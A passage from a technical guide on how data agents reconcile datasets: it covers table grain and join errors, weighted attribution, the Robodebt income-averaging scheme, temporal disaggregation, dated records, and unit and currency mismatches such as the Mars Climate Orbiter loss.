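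Their method attaches a rule to each column stating which functions may aggregate it and over which dimensions. Population, for instance, can be summed over city, state and country but not over year. Software then works out the rules for the result of each join, filter or aggregation, and can reject an invalid sum without reading the underlying rows. It can also accept the sum under a more accurate description. In the California example, 1,091,000 is correct if it is labeled "population of cities with stores". The method works only if someone has written correct rules for the original columns.

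### Moving between coarse and fine data

When two sources differ in level of detail, an agent can usually add up the finer one, but splitting the coarser one requires an assumption. Suppose the manager now asks how much revenue each product brought in. The shop knows only that Ana spent £100 on the web and £50 in the store. Dividing her £150 in proportion to units gives £25 for tea, £50 for coffee and £75 for mugs, which is right only if all three cost the same per unit.

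A full breakdown of revenue by two channels and three products has six numbers. The revenue table fixes only two sums of them, which leaves four numbers free. If the shop also found the revenue for each product, that would add only two independent facts, because the product figures must again total £150, and two numbers would still be free. The same problem arises when splitting an annual figure into months.

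With areas there is a further complication, because the results can depend on where the boundaries run. Take four neighbourhoods on a grid:

| Neighbourhood | Loyalty cards | Online orders |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | 10 | 20 |
| North-east | 20 | 10 |
| South-west | 30 | 40 |
| South-east | 40 | 30 |

If a source merges neighbourhoods into north and south, the north has 30 cards and 30 orders and the south has 70 of each, so more cards seem to go with more orders. If it merges them into west and east, the west has 40 cards and 60 orders and the east has 60 cards and 40 orders, so the relationship reverses. Both sets of sums are correct, but the pattern depends on how the areas are grouped, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. An agent that joins two datasets by region can compare those regions, but it needs finer data to draw conclusions about neighbourhoods or households.

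### A formal definition of grain

The rules so far depend on someone noticing what a row represents at each step. Karayannidis defines grain mathematically so that a program can track it.

A set of columns is a grain of a table if each permitted row corresponds to exactly one combination of values in those columns, each combination corresponds to one row, and no smaller set of those columns has this property. In the shop's customers table, customer_no is a grain. The pair of customer_no and name also identifies each customer, but it isn't a grain because customer_no is enough by itself.

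For ordinary tables, this is what database theorists call a candidate key, as Karayannidis acknowledges. The definition also covers nested documents, data streams and the intermediate results of a query, for which databases record no key. It concerns all the rows a table may hold, not just its current ones, so the data alone can't reveal the grain. In a table with a single row, for example, any column identifies that row.

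Grains can be compared. One is finer than another if each of its values belongs to exactly one value of the other, and every value of the other has at least one such member. Order lines are finer than orders because each line belongs to one order. The shop's revenue and units tables have grains that are not comparable: knowing the channel doesn't tell anyone the product, or the reverse. For such a pair, two further grains are important:

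- {customer, day}, the columns they share, is the most detailed level to which both tables can be added up.
- {customer, day, channel, product}, all their columns together, is the least detailed level that is finer than both.

The manager's question needs {customer, day}. The join produces {customer, day, channel, product}.

### Calculating the grain of a join

Karayannidis proves a general formula for this. Write G₁ and G₂ for the grains of the two tables and J for the columns on which the query joins them. The grain of the result is

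G₁ ∪ (G₂ − J),

which means all the columns of G₁, plus those columns of G₂ that are not in J. For the shop:

- G₁ = {customer, day, channel}
- G₂ = {customer, day, product}
- J = {customer, day}
- G₂ − J = {product}
- Result: {customer, day, channel, product}

The result is finer than both inputs, so the join can repeat rows from both. If the agent first aggregates each table to {customer, day}, G₂ − J is empty and the result stays at that grain.

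The order of the tables in the formula can affect the result. Suppose a bank joins a table of accounts, with one customer per account, to a table of customer addresses. The grain of the accounts table is {account} and that of the addresses table is {customer, address}. The formula gives {account, address} if the accounts table comes first, but {customer, address, account} if the addresses table does. The customer is superfluous in the second result because the account already determines it. The table whose grain contains fewer of the join columns should therefore come first. If each grain contains a join column that the other lacks, either order works.

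The formula also assumes that neither grain determines columns of the other except through the join. If a business rule breaks this assumption, the calculated grain can be too fine and cause a false alarm. Karayannidis gives a related case, in which a query prices each order with the rate whose validity period contains the order's date. If the periods never overlap, each order matches one rate and no order is repeated. But unless someone declares that the periods don't overlap, a program will treat the join as one that may multiply rows.

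### Following the grain through a whole program

An algorithm called CalcG applies such rules to a chain of operations. Its user declares the grain of each source table and the grain that the final result should have. CalcG then works through the steps in order:

| Operation | Grain of the result |
|---|---|
| Filter rows | Unchanged |
| Add a column computed from the same row | Unchanged |
| Drop columns | Unchanged if the remaining columns still identify each row; otherwise CalcG flags the step |
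| Group and aggregate | The grouping columns, without any that the others determine |
| Join on equal columns | The formula above |

It reads no data, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. At the end it compares the calculated grain with the declared one. Karayannidis classifies errors by the outcome of this comparison:

| Calculated grain | What has happened | Example when the manager wants one row per customer and day |
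|---|---|---|
| Equal to the intended one | The level of detail is right | Aggregate both tables, then join |
| Finer | Several rows stand where one should | Join without aggregating |
| Coarser | The program has merged rows that should be separate | Group by customer only |
| Not comparable | The result separates some things it should merge and merges others it should separate | Group by customer and product |

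But comparing the final grain with the declared one doesn't catch the error in the query that opened this section. After the faulty join, the agent groups by customer and day, so the final grain is {customer, day}, as declared, but the sums are still 450 and 12. To find the error, a program must also compare the grain at the join with the grains of its inputs. Karayannidis provides for this comparison, and shows that when part of a program ends with a finer grain than it started with, the first step that made the grain finer than the starting one is always a join, so a programmer knows where to look.

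This check has the opposite weakness, because it also flags harmless joins. Karayannidis counts a join as a fan trap whenever its result is finer than at least one of its inputs. The shop's join of orders with customers meets that definition, because Ana's customer row appears beside each of her orders. Adding up order amounts is still correct, and only sums of customer columns, such as a credit limit, would be too large. Sometimes the repetition is necessary, as in the example of Huang and colleagues, where the price table lists each item once and the revenue is right only if the join repeats the price for every purchase. So a program also needs to know which table each summed column came from and whether its values should repeat. Karayannidis leaves such rules, with a permitted range of grains for each aggregate, to future work.

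If an agent removes the line number from a table of order lines, several rows share an order number. The formula assumes that each table's grain identifies its rows, so a later join on order number looks correct even though it can inflate the totals. CalcG therefore has to flag the error at the step that dropped the column.

Karayannidis also describes a real fault, with the details anonymized. A source system regularly sent a full copy of every order, leaving out any deleted lines. The receiving program used the latest copy of each line, when it should have used the latest copy of the whole order. If one copy of an order had lines for tea and coffee and the next had only coffee, the program took the tea line from the older copy and restored the deleted item. A first repair changed the table's label from "versions" to "events" but kept the level of detail, and the fault remained.

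### How well tested the theory is, and what it cannot detect

Karayannidis checked the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The Lean version contains 356 theorems and lemmas, derived from 55 axioms. By testing the axioms on a small example database, Karayannidis found that two of the original ones were false and removed them. The join formula also held in all 22,303 configurations tested in PostgreSQL.

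This is strong evidence that the formula is right. It doesn't show how many errors CalcG would find in working programs or how many false alarms it would raise. The only production fault in the paper is the one with the deleted order lines. The paper's estimate that checking grain would cut debugging costs by 98–99% is based on assumed error rates and prices.

CalcG also depends on the declared grains. A scan of the data can disprove a declaration by finding one repeated value, but it can't supply one. Karayannidis notes that modern data warehouses often record keys without enforcing them. If an agent guesses the grains from column names, a wrong guess can make CalcG's result wrong.

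The calculation does not detect duplicates that are already in the data. Suppose someone loads the units file twice. Ana will have 12 units instead of 6, even if the agent aggregates before joining and every table has its declared grain. A false match can also inflate her total by attaching another customer's purchases to her.

CalcG also cannot tell whether a chasm trap has occurred, because that depends on which rows lack a match. It can point out chains of joins where rows might get lost. To prevent the loss, Karayannidis recommends using outer joins or adding a special "unknown" record that every row without a proper match can refer to.

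### Sharing out an amount with weights

Aggregating tables before joining them removes detail that some questions need. Huang and colleagues consider a retailer that wants to know how much revenue comes from each source of advertising. One customer spent 20 and saw a Google and a Facebook advertisement. Another spent 50 and saw only the Google one. A plain join credits the 20 to both sources, so Google gets 70 and Facebook gets 20. The total is then 90, although the customers spent 70.

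Huang and colleagues solve this by weighting each advertisement view so that each customer's weights add up to 1, which keeps the join from changing total spending. If the first customer's two views get 0.5 each, Google receives 60 and Facebook 10. Maximum and minimum don't need weights, because repeating a value doesn't change them.

The user chooses the weights. Besides equal shares, Huang and colleagues offer giving everything to the first or last view, giving fixed shares to the first and last, and sharing in proportion to another column. For Ana's £150, two of these choices give:

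| Product | Units | Equal weights | Proportional to units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | £50 | £25 |
| Coffee | 2 | £50 | £50 |
| Mugs | 3 | £50 | £75 |

Both columns add up to £150, so a check of the total can't tell which is closer to the truth.

Commercial software often makes this choice without telling the user. Huang and colleagues examined five products with a semantic layer, which is a maintained set of approved definitions, formulas and join rules between raw tables and their users. On the advertising question, two products couldn't give an answer and three removed duplicates by rules the user hadn't chosen. Tableau, for example, gave Google 50 and Facebook 20. This is valid if Facebook deserves all the credit for the first customer, but the user isn't told about this assumption. The survey dates from 2023, and the products may have changed since.

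Weighting and grain checks solve different problems. A grain check can detect that a join may repeat revenue before anyone runs the query, but it can't determine how much of the revenue belongs to tea. Weighting gives an answer that keeps the total intact, but the answer depends on an assumption. Huang and colleagues also criticize strict summarizability rules for excluding such questions altogether, even though businesses often ask them.

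For revenue and units per customer per day, the agent needs no weights, because aggregating first gives the exact answer. For revenue by product, it can try more than one set of weights and see whether the decision changes. Coffee gets £50 either way, but tea gets £25 or £50 depending on the weights. If the shop would stop selling tea that brings in £25 in revenue but keep it at £50, the agent should ask for the price list before it cancels the order.

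## Matching data that cover different time periods

Dividing an annual income into fortnights requires an assumption about when the money was earned. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight, and on that basis demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. The error came from comparing annual figures with fortnightly ones, so it could occur even when the annual figures were accurate.

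### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits under the name Centrelink. Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, explains that entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, while the tax office recorded income for the financial year, which runs from 1 July to 30 June. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, sets out the calculation. The department:

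1. obtained the person's employment income for the year from the tax office
2. divided it evenly over the fortnights of that year
3. compared each fortnight's share with the income that the person had reported for it
4. invited the person to show that the difference was not unreported income
5. demanded part of the benefit back if the person did not do so.

In a hypothetical case with simplified rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight (in Australian dollars, as are all amounts here) and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights without claiming anything, then loses the job and spends 13 fortnights on the benefit with no income.

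| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $500 |
| Overpayment according to averaging | $0 | $450 |
| True overpayment | $0 | $0 |

The year's income is $26,000, so averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight. The calculated overpayment is then 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450 for each fortnight on benefit, or $5,850 over 13 fortnights, although the person owes nothing.

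Deanna Amato's year followed a similar pattern. Whiteford reports in an article for Austaxpolicy that she worked full-time for the first half of the financial year, then became a student and claimed a benefit only for the second half. The department claimed just over $3,200 from her, plus a 10% penalty. After she went to court, it collected details from her employers and cut the debt to $1.48. Whiteford adds that a freedom-of-information request later revealed that the department had underpaid her by $480.

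According to the overview chapter of the royal commission (a public inquiry) into the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department often averaged over the period of employment stated by the employer. This could be shorter than a year, but employers didn't have to be more precise than the financial year. A shorter period could also mislead. For example, if a student works for two weeks in each holiday, the employer may report one continuous period from the first day to the last (Glenn, 2017, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*).

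Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated complaints about the scheme and also describes a security guard with irregular shifts. The online system showed the guard his income for the year, and he accepted the figure because it was correct. The system then averaged that income and calculated a debt of $3,777.43. The department reduced the debt to zero after he supplied more details.

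### Averaging and rules with thresholds

Write r(x) for the amount by which an income of x reduces the benefit. Under the simplified rules, r(x) is zero up to $100 and then rises by 50 cents per dollar. It stops at $500, when income reaches $1,100, because the benefit can't fall below zero. For someone who spends n fortnights on benefit, with incomes x₁ to xₙ, the correct total reduction is

r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(xₙ).

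Averaging replaces this with n × r(x̄), where x̄ is the average income over the whole year. One source of error is that x̄ can include fortnights without benefit, when the rule did not apply. This caused the error in the example above, and would have caused it even if r were a straight line.

The other source of error is that r is not a straight line. Applying such a rule to an average generally gives a different answer from averaging the rule's results. The following people are on benefit all year, so only this second error affects them:

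| Income in alternate fortnights | Correct reduction over two fortnights | Reduction after averaging | Error over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 and $0 | $50 + $0 = $50 | $0 + $0 = $0 | $650 too low |
| $1,000 and $1,000 | $450 + $450 = $900 | $450 + $450 = $900 | None |
| $2,000 and $0 | $500 + $0 = $500 | $450 + $450 = $900 | $5,200 too high |

In the first row, averaging spreads the income so thinly that none of it exceeds the $100 threshold. In the last, it moves income from fortnights when the benefit is already zero to fortnights when there is still benefit to lose. By Jensen's inequality, applying a rule that curves upwards to an average gives a result no higher than applying it to each value and averaging the results. If the rule curves downwards, the result is no lower. A rule with both a threshold and a limit curves upwards at one and downwards at the other, so the direction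 of the error depends on the person. Glenn reports that averaging favoured some recipients and overstated the debts of others, and that the department had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

Income tax bands, bulk discounts and overtime rates also have thresholds. An agent that has only an average should not apply such a rule to it unless the agent knows that the underlying amounts barely vary.

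### How much recipients' incomes varied

Whiteford tested that condition for the royal commission, using government records from 2010–11 to 2018–19, and summarized the results for Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with around 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. Among people with variable incomes, more than 90% had periods when they earned at least $100 a fortnight more or less than their average, and more than 80% had periods when the difference exceeded $200.

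Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. In 2015–16 about 500,000 people joined Newstart and 325,000 left it. The government should have expected all this, because it had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work.

The department could have tested income averaging before it sent any letters, because it already held verified fortnightly incomes for some recipients. It could have averaged those incomes, applied the benefit rules and compared the results with the correct entitlements to measure the error.

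### One job counted as two

Robodebt also failed to link some records of the same employer. The department's file might list a job at "Maccas", an Australian nickname for McDonald's, while the tax office listed the company's formal name. Glenn confirms that the system could miss income already declared under a nickname, and that trading names caused the same problem. According to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, failed matches between employer names led the system to count the same earnings twice.

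Under the simplified rules, a person who earns $400 in a fortnight loses $150 of benefit. If the system counts the job twice, it records $800 and deducts $350, which creates a false debt of $200. This can happen to someone with a steady income, so better data on timing would not prevent it. Compliance officers previously caught such cases by looking up the company or asking the person.

### The removal of human checks

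The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. According to Glenn, the comparison identified about 300,000 likely overpayments a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 with the highest risk. They asked the recipient for payslips, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer if necessary, and used averaging only as a last resort.

Under Robodebt the department stopped asking employers for evidence, and recipients had to find it themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left five or more years earlier. The department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, and the government expected the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years. Whiteford observes that the jump from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week should have been a warning, since it implied either that most of the new cases were spurious or that the old system had been extremely weak.

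Averaging, once the exception, became the usual method. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, by 27 January 2017 the department had used it to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The scheme used no language model or other machine learning. Whiteford remarks that dividing annual income by 26 "scarcely qualifies as an algorithm", and a data agent could write the same calculation in one line of SQL.

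### Warnings that officials had

People had noticed the problem with averaging before Robodebt began, so better detection alone would not have stopped it. Glenn quotes the department's own guidelines, which warned that averaging over 12 months would give an incorrect result for someone who had worked only part of the year. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 avoided the legal problem by not mentioning averaging.

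The warnings continued once the scheme was running. Whiteford reports that lawyers in a later class action revealed that officials had told the minister by March 2017 that a third of the debts fell to zero on review. The lawyers also revealed that the department had not challenged 76 unfavourable tribunal decisions. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit this kind of averaging, but the department responsible never had the advice finalized.

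Oversight failed too. Glenn accepted in the 2017 report that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had, and ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled the ombudsman's investigation and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated.

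In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady amount over exactly the period the employer reported. The department stopped relying on averaging alone that November.

### Findings, refunds and settlements

The royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It describes families who were struggling financially receiving debt notices at Christmas, and mentions reports of a young man's suicide. In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel $1.751 billion in debts.

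The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would help with any automated combination of data. It recommended that agencies document their assumptions and data sources, explain automated decisions in plain language, and make the rules available for independent experts to examine.

An earlier class action had brought $112 million in compensation. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, including $475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The company that financed the case has since appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). In September, Parliament passed a bill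 to protect the compensation from deductions. Payments are due by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

### Income apportionment

Another Australian practice, income apportionment, spread pay over days instead of months. A payslip often covered parts of two benefit fortnights, because employers and Centrelink started their fortnights on different days. Centrelink divided the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered to decide how much belonged to each benefit fortnight. But the law at the time assigned income to the fortnight in which a person earned or received it.

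Suppose a payslip for $400 covers the last week of one benefit fortnight and the first week of the next, and the person worked only in the first of those weeks. Under the simplified rules, the correct reduction is $150 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second. Apportionment assigns $200 to each fortnight, so the benefit is reduced by $50 in each, or $100 in total. The error here favours the recipient, but with other patterns of work it goes against them.

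In October 2020, a senator questioned whether this practice was lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later investigated but published only a statement, because the full report contained confidential legal advice. Ending yearly averaging had not fixed the underlying problem, because data for two periods of equal length can still differ if the periods start on different days.

### What a total can prove

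Before splitting a total, an agent can work out the range of results the total allows. In the first example, the person earned $26,000 in the year and spent 13 fortnights on benefit. If all the income fell in the other 13 fortnights, the debt is zero. If at least $1,100 fell in every fortnight on benefit, the person was entitled to no benefit and owes 13 × $500 = $6,500. The annual figure is compatible with both, so the agent can't conclude from it that any debt exists.

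Now suppose the person had claimed the full benefit for all 26 fortnights and reported no income. The debt could be as small as $500, if nearly all the income fell in one fortnight, or as large as $11,800, if it was spread evenly over 24 fortnights. The annual figure proves here that the department overpaid, but someone still has to obtain the payslips to find out by how much.

This test needs no assumption about timing. If the agent would take the same action at both ends of the range, it can go ahead without finer data.

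### Splitting a coarse series

Sometimes an estimate is good enough. Statistical offices regularly estimate quarterly or monthly figures from yearly ones, a process called temporal disaggregation. A standard method, from a 1971 paper by Gregory Chow and An-loh Lin, uses an indicator, which is a related series that is available quarterly or monthly.

Suppose the shop knows its revenue only by year but has its card payments by quarter. Chow and Lin assume that

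yₜ = βxₜ + uₜ,

where yₜ is the unknown revenue in quarter t, xₜ is the card payments and uₜ is an error. Nobody can estimate β from quarterly revenue, because nobody has it. But adding up the four quarters of each year gives an equation in yearly totals with the same β, which the shop can estimate from several years of accounts.

Say the estimate is 2, and this year's revenue was £118,000. Doubling the card payments gives £110,000, which leaves £8,000 to distribute. If the errors in different quarters are independent and equally variable, each quarter gets £2,000:

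| Quarter | Card payments (£000) | Card payments × 2 | Estimated revenue (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | 13 | 26 | 28 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 42 |
| Year | 55 | 110 | 118 |

The usual version assumes instead that each error resembles the one before it. It spreads the remainder more smoothly and so avoids artificial jumps between December and January. In matrix form, with X for the indicators, Y for the yearly totals, C for the matrix that adds quarters into years and V for the covariances of the errors, the estimate is

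ŷ = Xβ̂ + VC′(CVC′)⁻¹(Y − CXβ̂).

The method assumes that the indicator has the same relationship to revenue in every quarter as it has from year to year. If customers use cards more often at Christmas, the method will assign too much revenue to the fourth quarter. A change over the years, such as a general move from cash to cards, also breaks the assumption.

In the same year, Frank Denton proposed an alternative that needs no estimate of β. Its proportional form keeps the ratio of revenue to card payments as steady as possible from one quarter to the next while matching the yearly totals. For a single year, it just multiplies each quarter's card payments by 118/55, so the fourth quarter gets £42,900 instead of £42,000.

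Both sets of estimates add up to £118,000. An analyst can choose between the methods by testing them on a similar series with known quarterly values. The analyst adds the quarters into yearly totals, splits those totals using each method and compares the results with the original quarterly values.

When the only indicator is a constant and the errors are independent, the Chow–Lin formula divides the total equally among the periods. Robodebt's division by 26 is therefore the special case in which the analyst has no information about timing. An equal split may be acceptable for a chart of total wages, where errors for different people partly cancel, but not for deciding what one person owes.

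### Years that start on different dates

Two figures labelled "2025" can cover different periods. For example, the calendar year 2025 and the Australian financial year that ended in June 2025 overlap by only 181 days. An agent can detect the mismatch by writing down the first and last day of each period and counting the days they share.

If monthly figures exist, the agent can add up the right months. Otherwise it has to combine parts of two financial years. Suppose the shop's revenue was £100,000 in the year to June 2025 and £140,000 in the year to June 2026. Taking half of each gives £120,000 for calendar 2025. But if 70% of each year's sales fall between July and December because of Christmas, the correct figure is 30% of £100,000 plus 70% of £140,000, which is £128,000.

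Data sources may also start and end their days at different times. If one system's day ends at midnight in London and another's at midnight in Sydney, the same order can appear under two dates.

### Facts as they stood at the time of an event

The shop's customers table gives one town for each customer. In March, Ana lived in Leeds, and the March report showed sales of 65 for Leeds and 60 for York. If she moves to York in June and the shop updates her row, an agent that reruns the March report will find 125 for York and nothing for Leeds, although no order has changed.

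To prevent this, the shop can keep a row for each address with the dates between which it was valid:

| customer_no | town | valid_from | valid_to |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Leeds | 1 January | 1 June |
| C1 | York | 1 June | |

The agent then joins each order to the row where valid_from ≤ order date < valid_to, treating an empty valid_to as "still valid". Every order should match exactly one row. If the address history has a gap, orders dated in the gap match no row (a chasm trap). If periods overlap, orders dated in the overlap match more than one (a fan trap).

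A table without such dates usually holds only the current state. To confirm this, the agent can rerun an old report and compare the result with a saved copy. If the figures for a closed period differ, something has overwritten the earlier data.

### Revised figures and old copies

Figures can also change because their publisher learns more. Suppose a statistical office estimates first-quarter output at 100. Three months later, it publishes 101 for the second quarter and revises the first quarter to 102. An agent that compares the second-quarter figure with its saved copy of the original first-quarter figure will report growth of 1%, when the latest release shows a fall of about 1%. The agent can catch this by comparing the figures' release dates and downloading the earlier period again to see whether it has changed. For a growth rate, both figures should normally come from the same release.

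Glenn reports that the department running Robodebt repeated its match with the tax office before using old results, in case people had since amended their tax returns. It was less careful with addresses, and sent one woman's letters to her parents' home, where she had not lived for years. Because she didn't reply, the system used the tax office's data and raised a debt of $1,441.64, which an officer later cut to $267.51.

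To detect a stale copy, an agent should look at the dates inside it. A program may have copied a file this morning from a source that stopped updating last month, so the file's date doesn't reliably show how recent the data is. The agent can compare the latest transaction in the copy with the latest in the original, or check whether the number of rows per day drops suddenly towards the end. For addresses and other facts that rarely change, it needs the date someone last confirmed them.

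### Information from after the decision

Suppose the shop wants to test a rule for predicting, on 31 March, which customers will stop buying. One input is each customer's total refunds. If the table includes refunds from April, many of them will belong to customers who had already complained and left. The rule will look accurate in the test but fail in use, because April's refunds won't exist yet when the shop makes its prediction.

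Each record needs two as-of dates, one for when the fact became true and one for when the system recorded it. For example, a shop may agree a refund on 28 March but enter it on 4 April. Checking that the refund is dated in March would not reveal that it was missing from the database on 31 March. For each decision, the agent should use the latest version recorded on or before the decision date. It can then repeat the test without anything recorded after that date. If the accuracy drops sharply, the original result probably depended on information that was not yet available.

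If the tables record only the date of the event, the agent can't reconstruct what the shop knew on 31 March. It can instead start saving a dated copy of each table every day and test the rule on decisions made from then on.

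## Reconciling units, scales and currencies

Two amounts for the same customer and month can't be compared directly if one is in pounds and the other in pence. If the shop's yearly revenue of £118,000 appears as 118 under the header "Revenue (£000)", a program that copies the column as "revenue" keeps the 118 but loses the unit and the scale factor.

### How units and scales get lost

The same characters in a file can have several meanings:

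| Value in the file | One reading | Another reading | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | £118 | £118,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% | 100 |
| 1.250 | 1.25 (British format) | 1,250 (German format) | 1,000 |
| 200 | €200 | £200 | The exchange rate |

Other values in the column sometimes settle the question. If the column also contains "12.50", for example, the full stop must be a decimal point, because a thousands separator is followed by three digits.

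Currency conversions also need a date. Suppose a customer pays a shop €1,000 in January, when a euro is worth £0.80, and gets a full refund in June, when it is worth £0.90. At each day's rate, the shop received £800 and paid back £900, so it lost £100. At a single rate, the two amounts cancel out. The first calculation is right for the shop's cash in pounds, and the second is right for its net sales.

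*TrustDABench* (2026), a test of how reliably language models analyse data, includes a task that rescales a whole column, such as from kilograms to grams, and updates the header to match. The task leaves out currency conversions, columns with no stated unit, and questions where the conversion factor cancels out. If Leeds and York both record sales in pence, an agent that reads the amounts as pounds will still calculate each town's share of sales correctly. But if it uses the total to set next month's budget, the budget will be 100 times too large.

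### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it on 23 September 1999 as it was entering orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) identifies the root cause as a failure to use metric units in one piece of ground software.

The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to remove momentum built up in its flywheels. Each firing also changed its path slightly. The ground software calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigation software used to work out the spacecraft's course. The file's specification required newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software read an impulse of 44.5 newton-seconds as 10. The firings happened 10 to 14 times more often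 than the navigators had expected, and the small errors added up over the flight.

For the first four months, the navigators couldn't use the file because of formatting errors. Once the team had fixed these, the file loaded normally, but its data was in the wrong units. Within a week, the navigators could tell that the file understated the effect of the thruster firings. They couldn't measure by how much, because they tracked the spacecraft by its Doppler shift, which shows motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line.

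The spacecraft was meant to pass Mars at a height of 226 km. In the final week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was 110 km. NASA considered 80 km the lowest survivable height. When engineers later repeated the calculation with the right conversion factor, they got 57 km.

The spacecraft's own computer had been calculating the effect of each firing in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The investigators concluded that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

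### Dimensional analysis and unit types

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length or time, and a unit is a fixed amount of it, such as a metre or a second. Scientists have long checked equations on paper by working out the dimension or unit of each term. Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, describe a tool that does this for programs in Fortran, a language used in scientific computing. It relies on two main rules:

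1. A program may add, subtract or compare two quantities only if they have the same unit. Adding metres to seconds is an error.
2. When a program multiplies or divides quantities, it does the same to their units. Metres divided by seconds give metres per second.

Their example is the position of a moving object after time t:

x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀

The programmer declares that x is in metres, the starting speed v₀ in metres per second and the acceleration a in metres per second squared. The remaining units follow:

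- v₀t is part of a sum that gives metres, so t must be in seconds.
- ½at² is then in (m/s²) × s² = m, as it should be.
- The starting position x₀ must also be in metres.

If the programmer forgets to square t, the first term is in metres per second. The tool reports an error because the program is adding a speed to a length.

Some programming languages build these rules into their types, the categories that a compiler checks before a program runs. Microsoft's F# has had this feature since 2008, and the company's *Units of Measure in F#* mentions uses in finance as well as science. In *Avoiding Silly Mistakes with F# Unit of Measure*, Heath calculates the yearly income in pounds of someone who charges $100 an hour and works 32 hours a week for 47 weeks, at $1.45 to the pound. Multiplying by the exchange rate gives 218,080, which looks plausible, but F# reports its unit as dollars squared per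 pound per year. Dividing by the rate gives the correct £103,724 per year.

### What unit checks miss

These checks depend on someone declaring the right units. Suppose a programmer declares that Leeds's amounts are in pounds but doesn't declare a unit for York's, which are in pence. When the program adds them, a tool that infers units will assign pounds to York's amounts too, because otherwise the sum would be invalid.

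Danish and colleagues write that unit checking remains rare in scientific computing, possibly because adding unit declarations to existing programs takes so much work. *SA4U* (2022) describes a way to reduce that work by taking units from the files that define an interface between systems and applying them to the program's variables.

Declared units can also disappear when data leave a program. According to *Units of Measure*, part of the F# language specification, units are not used while a program is running. A number written to a file therefore has no unit unless the programmer includes one. If the orbiter's navigation program had used unit types, its programmers would have declared the incoming impulse in newton-seconds, as the mission's specification required, and the check would have passed. Unit checking could have detected the error only in the program that wrote the file.

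A check of dimensions alone is weaker still. It would have accepted pound-force seconds in place of newton-seconds, because both measure impulse, just as it accepts feet in place of metres. Even a full unit check can't distinguish quantities that share a unit, such as prices with and without tax.

### Testing units from the numbers

When no unit is on record, an agent may be able to infer it from the values. The simplest test is whether they fall within an expected range. Adults' heights between 1.5 and 2.0 are in metres, and those between 150 and 200 are in centimetres. This works because adults' heights differ by much less than a factor of 100. The test is less reliable for the shop's orders, which run from £2 to £500, or from 200 to 50,000 in pence, so an amount of 300 could be in either unit.

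The ratio to a second source's figure is usually more informative. If York's recorded sales are 100 times its card company's payments for the same orders, York is probably recording sales in pence. Statistical offices use such tests on surveys, where respondents may answer in different units.

Another method looks for clusters. Multiplying a value by 1,000 adds 3 to its base-10 logarithm, so answers in the wrong unit form a second cluster at a known distance from the first. In an article in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005), Di Zio, Guarnera and Luzi of Istat, Italy's statistical office, used this to calculate the probability that an answer is in the wrong unit. For the shop, write y for the logarithm of an amount, f for the distribution of the logarithms when amounts are in pounds, and π for the share of amounts in pence. Then

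P(pence) = π · f(y − 2) / [(1 − π) · f(y) + π · f(y − 2)].

Suppose a typical order is £32, about two-thirds of orders are between £13 and £79, the logarithms follow a normal distribution, and a tenth of the amounts are in pence:

| Recorded amount | Chance that it is in pence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below 0.001% | Keep |
| 500 | 57% | Human review |
| 3,200 | Above 99.99% | Divide by 100 |

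If all of York's amounts share one unit, the agent can instead compare York's median order amount with that of Leeds. Comparing the median of a hundred orders can reveal the unit, which was unclear from the single amount of 500.

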